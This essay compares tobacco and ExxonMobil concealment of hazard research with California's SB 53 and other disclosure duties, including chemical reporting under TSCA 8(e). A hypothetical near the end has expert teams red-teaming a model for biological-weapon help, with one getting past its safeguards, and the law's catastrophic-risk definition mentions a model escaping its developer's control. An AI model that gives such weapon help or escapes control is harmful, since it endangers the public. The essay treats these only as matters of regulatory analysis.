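# Transparency Mandates and Whistleblower Protections for AI Developers, Compared with the Tobacco and Oil Era

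## How tobacco firms kept their hazard research private

Transparency mandates are laws that require a company to publish information or give it to a regulator. Whistleblower protections are laws that forbid employers from punishing workers for reporting a danger or a breach of the rules. California and the European Union now apply such rules to the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 1, 2026. The EU has its AI Act and a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show they comply with the Act.

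AI developers do much of the research into the dangers of their own models while also selling them. Cigarette makers likewise studied and sold their own product for half a century, while oil companies were in a rather different position. Hazard research is a company's own study of the harm its product may cause. Concealment means keeping a hazard finding from people who could act on it, and cigarette companies did this by withholding findings, denying them and placing them under legal secrecy. Historians can be unusually confident of this because lawsuits eventually forced the companies to release millions of internal papers.

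### The Frank Statement and the research council

In December 1953 the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York with Hill & Knowlton, a public relations firm. Scientists had begun to publish evidence linking smoking to lung cancer, and the executives wanted to plan a response, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. The D.C. Circuit, in *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), the appeals ruling in the government's later fraud case, named the five companies whose presidents took part: Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard and American Tobacco. They agreed that none of them would present its own cigarettes as less dangerous than a rival's. A company that learned how to make a less harmful cigarette could not advertise the fact without breaking the agreement, so it had little reason to pay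 for the research.

On January 4, 1954, the companies ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". According to *TIRC Announced*, a note in the industry's archived papers, it appeared in more than 400 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers. The signatories wrote that they believed their products were "not injurious to health". They said they accepted people's health as a responsibility above every other business concern and promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", led by a nationally respected scientist.

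To carry out the promise, the tobacco companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. Hill & Knowlton ran the committee from rooms one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building. *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, Bero's chapter for the European Environment Agency, reports that internal Brown & Williamson papers show the companies founded the committee for public relations, to persuade people that the hazard was unproven.

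A second joint body, the Tobacco Institute, handled press releases and pamphlets. The companies paid it more than $600 million over four decades, according to the Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, which summarizes the trial findings. The Institute took the position the industry held for more than forty years, that the link between smoking and disease remained an "open question". A senior Philip Morris executive later explained that the purpose was to give smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking".

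### What the companies knew

The trial court found that the companies had documented a large number of known carcinogens in cigarette smoke by the time the Frank Statement ran. In 1953 Claude Teague, a young chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed 78 scientific papers and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. The papers were public, so in this case Reynolds kept only Teague's opinion of them private. But Alan Rodgman, another Reynolds chemist, wrote in a 1962 internal report that much of the department's data on smoke remained unpublished because it concerned carcinogenic compounds or material the company might patent.

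In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler found that the evidence of smoking's hazards grew between 1953 and 1964 without yet producing a scientific consensus. The US Surgeon General's report marked that consensus in 1964. Some executives may have expected the early studies to prove wrong, so some of the denials in the 1950s may have been sincere. But Kessler also found that the companies recognised the growing evidence internally before 1964 and still jointly denied it. Honest doubt is a very weak excuse for the denials after 1964, which continued for another three decades.

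The companies were well ahead of outside science in understanding nicotine. In 1962 Sir Charles Ellis, a scientist with British American Tobacco, Brown & Williamson's parent company, told a company conference that nicotine was "a very fine drug" and praised smoking as a way of taking it, in a passage quoted on PBS's *Act I, Scene 2*. On July 17, 1963, Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote a memo quoting research that compared nicotine with the new tranquillisers. He added "Moreover, nicotine is addictive" and concluded that the company was in the business of selling an addictive drug. Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo* reproduces long extracts from the memo.

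Yeaman's memo lists the diseases as what one should "assume the Surgeon General's committee to say", though Frontline's commentary treats the memo as an admission that cigarettes cause lung cancer. His statement about addiction has no such qualification. Yeaman did think the odds were heavily against proving smoke harmless. He also urged the industry to accept responsibility for large-scale cancer research and to put a voluntary warning on the packet, and joked that this might get him tarred and feathered. The industry did neither at the time, and the public learned nothing of the finding, even though a company's senior lawyer had seen its importance and recommended some candour.

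*Nicotine and addiction* (1995), an analysis of leaked company papers in the medical journal JAMA, describes how employees of Brown & Williamson and British American Tobacco studied and discussed nicotine's pharmacology from 1962 to 1984. According to an August 1978 Brown & Williamson memo, quoted in SourceWatch's *Future Consumer Reaction to Nicotine*, very few consumers knew nicotine was addictive or a poison. That same year, industry representatives met at the Council for Tobacco Research to discuss a grant for a drug that would block nicotine's effects. A memo from the meeting recorded the worry that such a product "would put tobacco companies out of business", as the Minnesota Daily reported from a later trial.

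In 1994 the heads of the cigarette companies each testified to Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive. One of them, Thomas Sandefur, ran Yeaman's old company. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* prints the executives' answers next to Yeaman's sentence.

Low-tar cigarettes are the third case, and perhaps the most damaging, because the hidden finding bore directly on a choice that worried smokers were making. By the late 1960s and early 1970s the companies understood that people who switched to low-tar brands compensated by puffing more often, inhaling more deeply or covering the filter's ventilation holes with their fingers, so their tar intake did not fall. The D.C. Circuit noted from the trial evidence that for some time the companies understood this better than regulators or public health researchers did. Meanwhile, they sold the brands as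 "health reassurance".

The harm from concealment therefore differed by subject. Outside scientists had found the link between smoking and cancer themselves, and the companies' silence and denials prolonged doubt about it. On nicotine and low-tar cigarettes, the companies knew things that outsiders did not know and could not easily find out.

### How the secrecy worked

In the discovery stage of an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents. A company study showing harm was thus the best evidence a sick smoker's lawyer could hope to find. Much of what the companies did with their research makes sense only as a response to that threat.

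One method was to do sensitive research abroad. Philip Morris executives began planning a laboratory for animal studies of secondhand smoke in 1968, and in 1970 the company bought a German research institute, INBIFO. It hired Ragnar Rylander, a Swedish university professor, to coordinate the work. Rylander passed the results to executives in the United States, who decided which to publish and which to keep secret. According to Bero, Philip Morris did not publish studies indicating that the smoke drifting from a burning cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales, but a study suggesting an association between green tea and lung cancer was published. A University of Geneva commission later concluded that Rylander had acted as a sponsored agent of the industry in directing the research there.

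Even a report written in Germany or Brazil could reach an American affiliate and turn up in discovery. J. K. Wells, a lawyer at Brown & Williamson, addressed this risk in a February 1986 memo, advising that the parent company should find good lawyers and "cease producing information in Canada, Germany, Brazil and other places" that would help plaintiffs.

The companies also routed results through lawyers. Courts generally cannot make a client reveal confidential communications with a lawyer made to obtain legal advice, and the companies tried to extend that protection to scientific research. Brown & Williamson's legal department controlled who saw internal scientific reports, and its lawyers devised ways to screen reports from affiliated companies so that attorney-client privilege would cover those about health. Two law firms that represented tobacco companies, Covington & Burling and Jacob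 & Medinger, chose and funded research projects, some of them on possible causes of illness other than smoking, such as genes, stress and low-protein diets.

From 1966, lawyers also made many of the funding decisions at the Council for Tobacco Research, the industry's public research body. Between 1972 and 1991 the council spent at least $14.6 million on "special projects". Its scientific advisory board did not review all of the research the council funded. In 1978 Ernest Pepples, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, described one aim of these projects as finding scientists and doctors who might testify for the industry in court or before legislators.

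Tobacco companies also limited what their scientists could study, though the evidence for this is less specific than for the laboratory in Germany or the legal screening. In the introduction to her 2006 opinion, Kessler found that lawyers told scientists "what research they should and should not undertake". The Hong Kong campaign group Clear The Air reprinted the introduction in *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris* (2006). She did not count the studies that never began, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Secondhand smoke is the clearest example. Internal papers show that the companies worried their own research would produce unfavourable results, and they set up the Center for Indoor Air Research to handle the subject with an appearance of independence.

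Between 1989 and 1993, the centre awarded $11.2 million to projects that outside scientists had reviewed, and 70 percent of those projects dealt with indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. It awarded another $4 million to projects that a board of tobacco executives approved. Almost two-thirds of these concerned secondhand smoke, but most measured how much of it people breathed rather than how it affected them.

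Tobacco companies also hid the extent of their role in research they sponsored. In 1981 the Japanese researcher Takeshi Hirayama published an influential study associating secondhand smoke with lung cancer. Tobacco companies paid for a Japanese study meant to show that such research misclassified smokers as non-smokers. Covington & Burling managed the project and an industry scientist supervised it, but the published paper listed an industry consultant as its only author and acknowledged only financial support from several tobacco companies. E. Yano, one of the original Japanese investigators, had kept the data and reported in 2005 that the paper left out data that did not fit its argument, and that the full set changed the conclusion.

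Kessler ruled that the government had not proved that the companies deliberately kept feasible, less hazardous cigarettes off the market. The record does support a finding that they concealed what they knew about their products.

### How the secrecy ended

The first large breach came when Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm that served Brown & Williamson, stole copies of the client's documents. The lawyers Dick Scruggs and Mike Moore passed them to Congress, and someone using the name "Mr. Butts" sent a set to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. JAMA published a group of studies of the documents on July 19, 1995. One of them, *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry*, described a sophisticated legal and public relations strategy to avoid liability for the diseases that tobacco causes.

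Many more documents became public after the leak, when Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross/Blue Shield settled their lawsuit against the major companies in 1998. Later that year, 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the industry, which released millions more and shut down the Center for Indoor Air Research. The University of California, San Francisco now keeps the papers in a searchable public collection, the Industry Documents Library. Most of what is known about INBIFO or the special projects comes from scholars who have since studied such documents.

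The federal government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a statute against organised crime. The trial began in September 2004 and ran for nine months, with live testimony from 84 witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. On August 17, 2006, Judge Kessler ruled that the companies had run a scheme to defraud smokers since 1953. Her opinion contained more than 4,000 numbered findings of fact, and she found that the companies had suppressed documents, information and research as part of the fraud. The companies appealed on the law. Their lawyer told the appeals court that they disagreed with the findings of fact but had not challenged any of them, and in 2009 the court upheld nearly all of the ruling on liability.

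The JAMA studies appeared 32 years and two days after Yeaman's memo. The Surgeon General reported in 1988 that nicotine was addictive, but that was still 25 years after Yeaman had put it in writing. The first court judgment that the industry's health claims amounted to racketeering came 52 years after the Frank Statement.

### Five conditions

An interval of that length was possible because of five conditions in which the companies operated, and a legislature could have written a rule to address each one.

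No law required the companies to publish their research or hand it over, so Philip Morris executives could choose which INBIFO results to publish. The Frank Statement's promise to support research was voluntary, as was cooperation with government scientists. When the Surgeon General's committee asked the industry for information before its 1964 report, the industry did not share its knowledge of nicotine, and the report gave the subject little attention.

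They also faced little penalty for false statements. Yeaman observed in 1963 that, with one exception, the companies had won every smoker's lawsuit that reached judgment. Staff at the Tobacco Institute recognised in an internal paper that their position might lead to a finding of "false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes". The companies carried on, and the financial risk proved small. An appeals court held in 2005 that RICO did not allow the government to recover past profits. Kessler could order the companies to publish corrections, but because of appeals and delays, these ran in newspapers and on television only in 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. Philip Morris paid $2.75 million for breaking a court order to preserve documents, a breach that involved eleven of its executives and officers,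 according to the Department of Justice's *United States v Philip Morris*, an index of the case files.

Insiders had almost no protection. Philip Morris sent the former company scientist Victor DeNoble a letter threatening action over a confidentiality agreement. Brown & Williamson hired private detectives and circulated a 500-page dossier against Jeffrey Wigand, its former head of research (Chamberlain, 2021, *Blowing the whistle on the tobacco industry*). Williams took the papers and got them out. Scientists had no obvious way to disclose a hazard finding lawfully and keep their careers.

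Anyone could analyse cigarette smoke, and government laboratories did so with smoking machines. But these tests missed the behaviour of smokers, who crave nicotine and sometimes cover the filter holes. Company researchers had already studied this behaviour, and no regulator or independent scientist could examine the companies' files on any scale until the lawsuits of the 1990s.

Legal secrecy was the last condition. Confidentiality agreements bound employees, and lawyers worked to keep laboratory research out of court. Kessler described the industry's claims of attorney-client privilege as "baseless", yet they helped to keep documents out of plaintiffs' hands for decades, because even an improper claim protects a company until somebody has the money and patience to contest it.

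One argument for the new AI rules is that concealment on the tobacco model needed these five conditions and the rules remove them, so AI developers cannot repeat what the tobacco companies did.

The first premise is an inference from one industry, and the record shows that all five conditions were present, but not that each was necessary. The companies also had a pact to keep a united front, which the Tobacco Institute's leaders considered "of prime importance." Liggett, the smallest of the major manufacturers, eventually broke it by admitting that smoking causes cancer and cooperating with prosecutors. Kessler found that the companies were still making false and misleading statements at the time of the trial, even though their papers had been public for years.

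The second premise depends on how particular statutes are worded, what exceptions they contain and whether anyone enforces them. "Cannot" is also a strong word, because if one condition is enough to hide a finding, rules that remove the other four may make concealment harder for a developer without preventing it.

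## Withholding a finding and contradicting it in public

Concealment can mean several acts, so whether a rule prevents it depends on which act the rule forbids. A company can leave a result unpublished, keep it from a regulator, publish it in a scientific journal while telling the public the opposite, or make sure nobody writes it down. All of these keep people from acting on a hazard, but the law treats them very differently.

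Companies can usually leave a result unpublished because they have no general duty to publish their research, though particular statutes can require it. SB 53, for example, requires the largest AI developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. Keeping a result from a regulator is likewise unlawful only where a law requires the company to report it. Publicly contradicting a finding can be fraud or violate consumer-protection or securities law, even if the company published the truth elsewhere.

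The law has the least reach when a company never writes a finding down. The Brown & Williamson lawyer J. K. Wells gave this kind of advice in his 1986 memo. *How Silicon Valley Uses Big Tobacco, Pharma, and Oil Tactics*, an opinion piece (Jones and Sunderland, 2025), describes more recent allegations against Meta. Several whistleblowers came forward in 2025 to say that managers and lawyers had shut down their research on harms to children. One felt uneasy about instructions to avoid research that would produce evidence of harm in virtual reality, and a manager replied, "swallow that ick". Another, Jason Sattizahn, said the company told researchers how to write reports to limit its risk.

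If these accounts are right, Meta's managers may have broken no duty to investigate, because a company generally has none unless a statute requires a test. A company with no record of a hazard can also deny it without contradicting its own files. SB 53 addresses this only indirectly, by requiring a large developer to follow its own frontier AI framework, the written rules it adopts for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. A developer that skips an assessment therefore violates this requirement only if its framework calls for that assessment.

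### Exxon's climate research

Exxon is a harder case than the cigarette companies because its scientists published a good deal of what they found. In July 1977 James Black, an Exxon scientist, briefed the company's management committee on the greenhouse effect and showed a graph in which carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. From about 1979 to 1982 the company's research arm, Exxon Research and Engineering, pursued three major climate projects, and in 1980 it hired Andrew Callegari, a university researcher who had already published peer-reviewed work on the subject. In 1982 the research arm prepared a briefing on the greenhouse effect that circulated widely among managers and was labeled "proprietary information for authorized company use only".

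Exxon ended the big projects in the early 1980s, but its scientists kept modelling the climate with academic colleagues and publishing their work. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) evaluated this work in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, using 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists. Seven internal memos and five papers contained a total of 16 projections of future temperature. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with outside researchers, and had taken the other four from third parties.

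Supran and colleagues then compared each projection with the temperatures observed from its publication up to 2019. They counted it as accurate if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two trends included zero. Because a model can miss the temperature merely by guessing future emissions wrongly, they also ran a second comparison that corrects for this. It uses radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, and scales the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

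implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

with forcing in watts per square metre. On the simple comparison, 10 of the 16 projections were accurate, and on the corrected one 12 were. Some documents contained several scenarios, and if each graph or table counts once, the figures are 10 of 12 and 9 of 12. The published range of 63 to 83 percent comes from these four ways of counting.

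The company's projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for 18 models that academic and government scientists published between 1970 and 2007. Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 100 percent means perfect agreement with observation and zero means no better than assuming no warming. The company's projections averaged 67 percent and the independent ones 69 percent. The company's worst was Black's from 1977, which forecast too much warming. Its best, at 99 percent, came from a 1985 paper by the Exxon scientist B. P. Flannery and an academic co-author, in a volume that the US Department of Energy published. The "proprietary" projection of 1982 scored 82 percent. An outsider who read the 1985 paper was therefore at least as well informed about future warming as an Exxon manager with the secret briefing.

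The paper discloses that two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported divestment campaigns, but their arithmetic is easy enough to check, and the temperature record is public. The numbers are weaker evidence of the company's state of mind, because nobody at Exxon in 1982 could know that the projection would score 82 percent in 2019. The uncertainty its scientists reported at the time is better evidence on whether the company misled anyone. It was about ±21 percent, which ruled out the possibility of no human-caused warming. Ten internal reports and one published paper from 1979 to 1985 also gave estimates of when the warming would become detectable. The median estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The UN's climate panel announced in 1995 that scientists had detected it.

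### The advertisements and Exxon's reply

Exxon's public position, according to a 1988 company memo, was to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science of the greenhouse effect. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". The company's own researchers published more projections from such models in 2003. A year later the company, which had become ExxonMobil in 1999, still said that scientific uncertainties limited its ability to judge the human role in recent climate change.

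*Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) compared the company's research with its advertorials, paid New York Times advertisements written in the style of editorials. Supran and Oreskes's 2020 addendum widened the search to 1,448 advertisements. Of the 39 that took a position between 1989 and 2004 on whether warming was real and human-caused, 28 expressed doubt. Of the 47 peer-reviewed papers that took a position, 39 acknowledged human-caused warming, as did 16 of the 20 internal documents.

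Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, published a rebuttal in the same journal. He objected that the original study had examined less than 3 percent of the available advertorials and had not clearly distinguished Exxon from Mobil. Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, answered that at most 4 percent of the advertorials took any position on warming, so a relevant sample was bound to be small. They also pointed out that Swarup relied on a critical review that ExxonMobil had hired an academic to write, and that his comment did not disclose the payment.

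The objection that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies has more force. Before the 1999 merger, Mobil placed the advertorials and Exxon did most of the well-known research, and Mobil could not contradict its own findings by disputing Exxon's. Supran and Oreskes reply that a 1983 Mobil status report warned that doubling carbon dioxide might cause 1.7 to 3.3°C of average warming. But the report also noted "considerable scientific uncertainty", which they concede was a fair description at the time. The contradiction is clearest after the merger, when one company owned both the research and the advertising. In 2000 ExxonMobil ran an advertorial accusing a US government climate assessment of relying on "unreliable models".

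ExxonMobil denies misleading anyone. It called the 2017 study "inaccurate and preposterous" and said its statements had been consistent with its understanding of climate science. In 2023 its spokesman Todd Spitler told the Associated Press that four decades of research had produced more than 150 papers, 50 of them peer-reviewed, and that the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists. He said critics were recasting "well intended, internal policy debates" as a disinformation campaign. Borenstein and Bussewitz (2023), in *Exxon scientists knew almost exactly how bad climate change would be*, also report the view of Donald Wuebbles, an atmospheric scientist who had worked with Exxon-funded researchers in the 1980s. Wuebbles was not surprised by what the company knew, since other scientists knew it too. He objected that the company was also paying people "to put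 out misinformation".

Exxon's publication record is good evidence against the charge that it hid its research, and people who repeat the slogan "Exxon knew" often overlook it. But the record strengthens the charge that Exxon contradicted its research in public, because the more closely its scientists agreed with the rest of their field, the harder it is to explain why its advertisements kept saying the science was so uncertain. Publishing in specialist journals also did little to inform drivers and voters, who read newspapers instead.

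### The New York trial

New York's attorney general sued ExxonMobil for fraud over what it told investors between 2013 and 2016 about the cost of future climate regulation, not over the advertorials or the research of the 1970s. The company used one set of assumed carbon costs, rising to about $80 a ton in most rich countries by 2040, to forecast demand for its products, and a separate set to estimate the expenses of particular projects. The state alleged that the company had misled investors about how it applied the two sets.

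Justice Barry Ostrager dismissed *People v Exxon Mobil Corp* (Ostrager, 2019) after twelve days of trial and 18 witnesses. The state had relied on the Martin Act, New York's securities law, which requires no proof that the company meant to deceive or that anyone relied on the statement. It does require a false statement or omission that is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. Ostrager found that the company had disclosed both sets of costs by 2014. No investor testified to having been misled, and the share price did not rise when the main reports came out. The state's lawyers had withdrawn their two other fraud claims, which did require proof of intent and reliance, before closing arguments ended.

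Ostrager wrote that this was "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case" and that nothing in the opinion absolved Exxon of responsibility for contributing to climate change. The ruling is therefore weak evidence about whether Exxon deceived the public on the science. It is better evidence of how hard a false-statement case can be to win, even under a generous statute and after an investigation that forced the company to produce millions of pages. Materiality also depends heavily on the audience. A statement that doesn't affect the share price may still mislead someone deciding how to vote or what to buy.

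Massachusetts is testing that wider question in a consumer-protection suit alleging that ExxonMobil deceived the public about climate change. Kusnetz (2026), in *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil*, reported that the state's court filings contained previously undisclosed papers on the company's internal deliberations. The filings also include the deposition of Joseph Weissman, a scientist in the company's former algae biofuel programme. The lawyers asked him about a press release that presented algae fuel as a climate solution the company would soon produce at scale. According to Regunberg's (2026) sharply critical *New documents show just how much Exxon knew*, he answered that all its clauses were "patently false" and added, "And I told them so". The state chose which testimony to disclose, and the company will be able to respond. But New York's case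 lacked a witness like Weissman, who says he told his employer that a public claim was false.

Other claims may end before trial. On October 5, 2026, the US Supreme Court heard a bid by ExxonMobil and Suncor to block a suit by the city and county of Boulder, Colorado. Kusnetz (2026) reported in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* that the ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar cases proceed. After the argument, Ford (2026) considered the outcome uncertain in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*.

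### SB 53's ban on false statements

Fraud and consumer-protection law apply to AI developers, and SB 53 leaves those laws in place. But they usually cover only falsehoods connected to a transaction. The Martin Act covers deception in connection with the sale of securities, and consumer law mainly covers what sellers tell buyers. If a developer plays down a danger to the general public in an interview, a court may not recognise that as misleading investors or customers.

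SB 53 bans certain false or misleading statements by AI developers whether or not a transaction is involved. According to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, a frontier developer may not make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer, one with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, also may not make such statements about whether it has implemented or complied with its own framework. The ban extends beyond official documents, so it covers a podcast as well as a report or a confidential submission to the state.

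A developer has not broken the ban if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believed a statement but never looked at the test results may not meet the reasonableness requirement, and one who knew that a plausible statement was false did not act in good faith. The exception protects honest scientific error, which matters in a young field where a sensible forecast can turn out badly wrong. It would probably have protected some of the tobacco executives of 1954, but few of those still denying the link between smoking and cancer after 1964.

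The ban covers only catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Cigarettes kill smokers one at a time over decades, and the climate warms gradually, so a similar ban for those industries would have missed both the denials about nicotine and the advertorials about climate models. The ban would also not cover a developer's lies about its chatbot's effect on users' mental health, which would fall under other laws.

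The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. For a company that barely counts as large, the maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The fine applies only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones are banned from making false statements about catastrophic risk but don't face this fine if they do.

### Three invented statements

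Suppose a large developer is about to release a model, and six expert teams have tried to get its help with a biological weapon. The safeguards stopped five of them. The sixth got past them in two days and obtained detailed, expert-level instructions. An internal report records this as the worst of the six results.

The developer announces, "No tester got past our safeguards against biological misuse." This is false, though it would have been true if the developer had never commissioned the sixth test. The statement concerns one of the listed kinds of catastrophic risk, and few facts would matter more to a reader. If the press officer had never seen the internal report, the company could plead good faith, but it would struggle to call the statement reasonable when it had not checked its own test results before describing them. Nothing in the announcement points to the sixth team, so the attorney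 general would need an insider, a suspicious outsider or the report itself to discover that the statement was false.

Now suppose the developer says: "We take biological risk extremely seriously, and we are confident that this model is safe to release." The ban probably does not reach this. Ostrager cited a securities ruling that requires statements specific enough to guarantee "some concrete fact or outcome", and a California court might well apply the same test. A statement of confidence is false if the people making it had none, but proving that means proving what they thought. The answer changes if the developer says that the release complied with its framework, and the framework forbids release after a breach like the sixth team's, because that statement can be checked. Unfortunately, this also gives developers a reason to write frameworks with few firm commitments.

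The hardest case is a statement that is literally true but leaves out a finding, such as "Five expert teams tried to get help with a biological weapon from this model, and all five failed." Readers will assume those were all the teams. The Martin Act expressly mentions concealment and suppression, whereas SB 53 mentions only statements. But "misleading" must add something to "false", and a half-truth like this is its most natural meaning. The attorney general would have a good case, and I think a stronger one than New York's, because the missing result is the one that bears most directly on the risk.

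The developer might answer that the sixth test was badly designed, or that publicising a successful attack would help attackers. The first answer could succeed if its scientists really had reached that view before the announcement. The developer could address the second concern lawfully, because SB 53 lets it redact its published documents to protect public safety if it keeps the full text for five years and, as far as safety permits, describes and justifies the redaction. If the developer published nothing about the six tests, the ban would not apply because there would be no statement, and only a duty to publish could cover its silence.

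## Earlier duties to report product hazards, and how companies kept them

While cigarette companies were hiding the hazards of their products, American law already required some other companies to disclose theirs. Since 1977, chemical manufacturers that find evidence of a substantial risk in their own studies have had to tell the government immediately. Cigarette makers had no such duty because Congress exempted tobacco from the law. The chemical industry's mixed record is probably the best evidence of how companies behave when they must report their hazard research.

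### How Congress exempted cigarettes

In 1972 Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Act and created a commission to protect the public from dangerous products. Manufacturers must notify the commission when they learn of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Consumer Product Safety Act*, describes the commission's jurisdiction as broad, except for a number of products that Congress explicitly excluded. A cigarette would otherwise fit the U.S. Code's definition of a consumer product, which covers articles for a consumer's "personal use, consumption or enjoyment", but the definition excludes "tobacco and tobacco products".

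The commission also enforced an older law, the Federal Hazardous Substances Act. In 1974 the American Public Health Association and Senator Frank Moss asked it to use that law against high-tar cigarettes. The commission said it had no authority to do so, but a federal judge disagreed in 1975. The next year Congress exempted tobacco from the law, and the exemption is still in the U.S. Code.

Also in 1976, Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act, which gives the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power over industrial chemicals. The act's definition of a chemical substance excludes "tobacco or any tobacco product", and the EPA's current regulations repeat the exclusion. This exemption mattered most because the act had separate sections on reporting, inspections and subpoenas, disclosure of data, penalties and employee protection, which correspond almost one for one to the conditions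 that allowed the tobacco companies to conceal their research.

If the act had covered cigarettes, it would have exposed little about smoking and lung cancer, because a company need not report what the EPA already knows. But Philip Morris would have had to report its unpublished animal studies of smoke drifting from a burning cigarette, because they were new evidence of a serious effect and executives in the United States received the results. The case is less clear for the research on smokers who puffed harder on low-tar brands, since it concerned people's behaviour and not the toxicity of a substance. However, the EPA also treats new data on exposure as reportable, and that research showed that smokers' exposure had not fallen.

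Congress passed one disclosure law for cigarettes, in 1984, which required manufacturers to give the health department an annual list of the ingredients they added to tobacco. Under the statute, the list did not identify which company used an ingredient or which brand contained it, and the companies could appoint a single agent to file for all of them. They did not have to report quantities. Because the law covered only added ingredients, it also left out the nicotine naturally present in the leaf and the compounds that form when tobacco burns.

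The government then had to guard the list as a trade secret. A custodian kept it in a locked cabinet, recorded the name of everyone who looked at it and made sure they had written instructions not to disclose it. The health secretary could report to Congress on ingredients that seemed dangerous. A congressional committee could also ask for the list, but the secretary then had to notify whoever had supplied it. Congress later set up similar arrangements for smokeless tobacco, according to the U.S. Code.

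In 1994, under pressure from Congress and the press, the companies published their combined list of 599 additives. The 1984 law was a transparency mandate in form, but the list did not show which brands contained which additives. Smokers could not use it to compare brands, and health officials could not use it to link an ingredient to a particular cigarette. When Massachusetts demanded ingredients brand by brand, the companies sued.

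### What section 8(e) requires

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act set a much stronger rule for chemical companies. Any company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical must inform the EPA immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. *Toxic Substances* (Auer, Kover and colleagues, 2016), a history by former EPA officials, traces the provision to concern that manufacturers had been slow to disclose dangers such as those of vinyl chloride, which caused a rare liver cancer in workers who handled it.

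The threshold for reporting under TSCA Section 8(e) is deliberately low. In its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), the EPA explained that the information need not prove the risk, and usually does not. A company must weigh the seriousness of the effect against the likelihood of exposure, and exposure matters less as the effect becomes more serious. For cancer and birth defects, the finding alone can be enough to require a report. The company may not weigh the chemical's economic benefits against the danger, or ignore a result because the chemical is still at the research stage.

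Companies originally had 15 working days to report, and since 2003 they have had 30 calendar days. *A Practitioner's Guide to the Toxic Substances Control Act*, a 1994 legal manual, explains that this period starts when any officer or employee capable of appreciating the information's significance obtains it. The information can be a finished study, a preliminary result given over the telephone or an old memo that a toxicologist finds in the files. Brown & Williamson's practice of sending scientific reports to its lawyers would not have delayed the deadline, because the scientists already knew the results.

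Companies do not have to report information that the EPA already has, that a major journal has published or that only corroborates a well-established effect. The EPA counts a study as corroboration only if it virtually duplicates an earlier one, with the same species, dose and route of exposure.

### The amnesty

Despite this guidance, the EPA had found from its enforcement cases by 1991 that some companies were weighing a bad result against their other evidence, deciding that the chemical was probably safe and reporting nothing. The agency held that a significant increase in tumours in one animal study had to be reported without further evaluation. Companies replied that the EPA had changed its interpretation and that its very high fines discouraged them from auditing their old files. The EPA denied changing its interpretation but responded to the complaint about fines with a one-time amnesty.

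A company that registered had to search its files and hand over every reportable study it found. It agreed that each late study was a violation, gave up its right to a hearing and paid $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. The act then allowed fines of up to $25,000 a day for each violation, so a single study withheld for a year could in theory have cost more than $9 million. The EPA warned that it would actively pursue violations by companies that did not register. In April it changed the timetable, and EPA (1991) said that it would look unfavourably on requests for more time from any company that had not yet submitted anything.

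About 125 companies registered and turned in thousands of studies, according to the *Practitioner's Guide*. Later accounts usually put the number of studies above 10,000. The companies themselves now classed all of these studies as reportable, and the duty to report had been in force for 14 years.

The number overstates deliberate concealment, though, partly because of how penalties were set. A company reached the $1 million ceiling with its 167th animal study, and every study after that was free and came with immunity. A large firm with a full archive therefore had good reason to send in anything remotely doubtful. Companies were also confused about what to report and kept asking for clarification during the programme. The EPA withdrew part of its guidance on environmental contamination because it could not settle what the wording covered.

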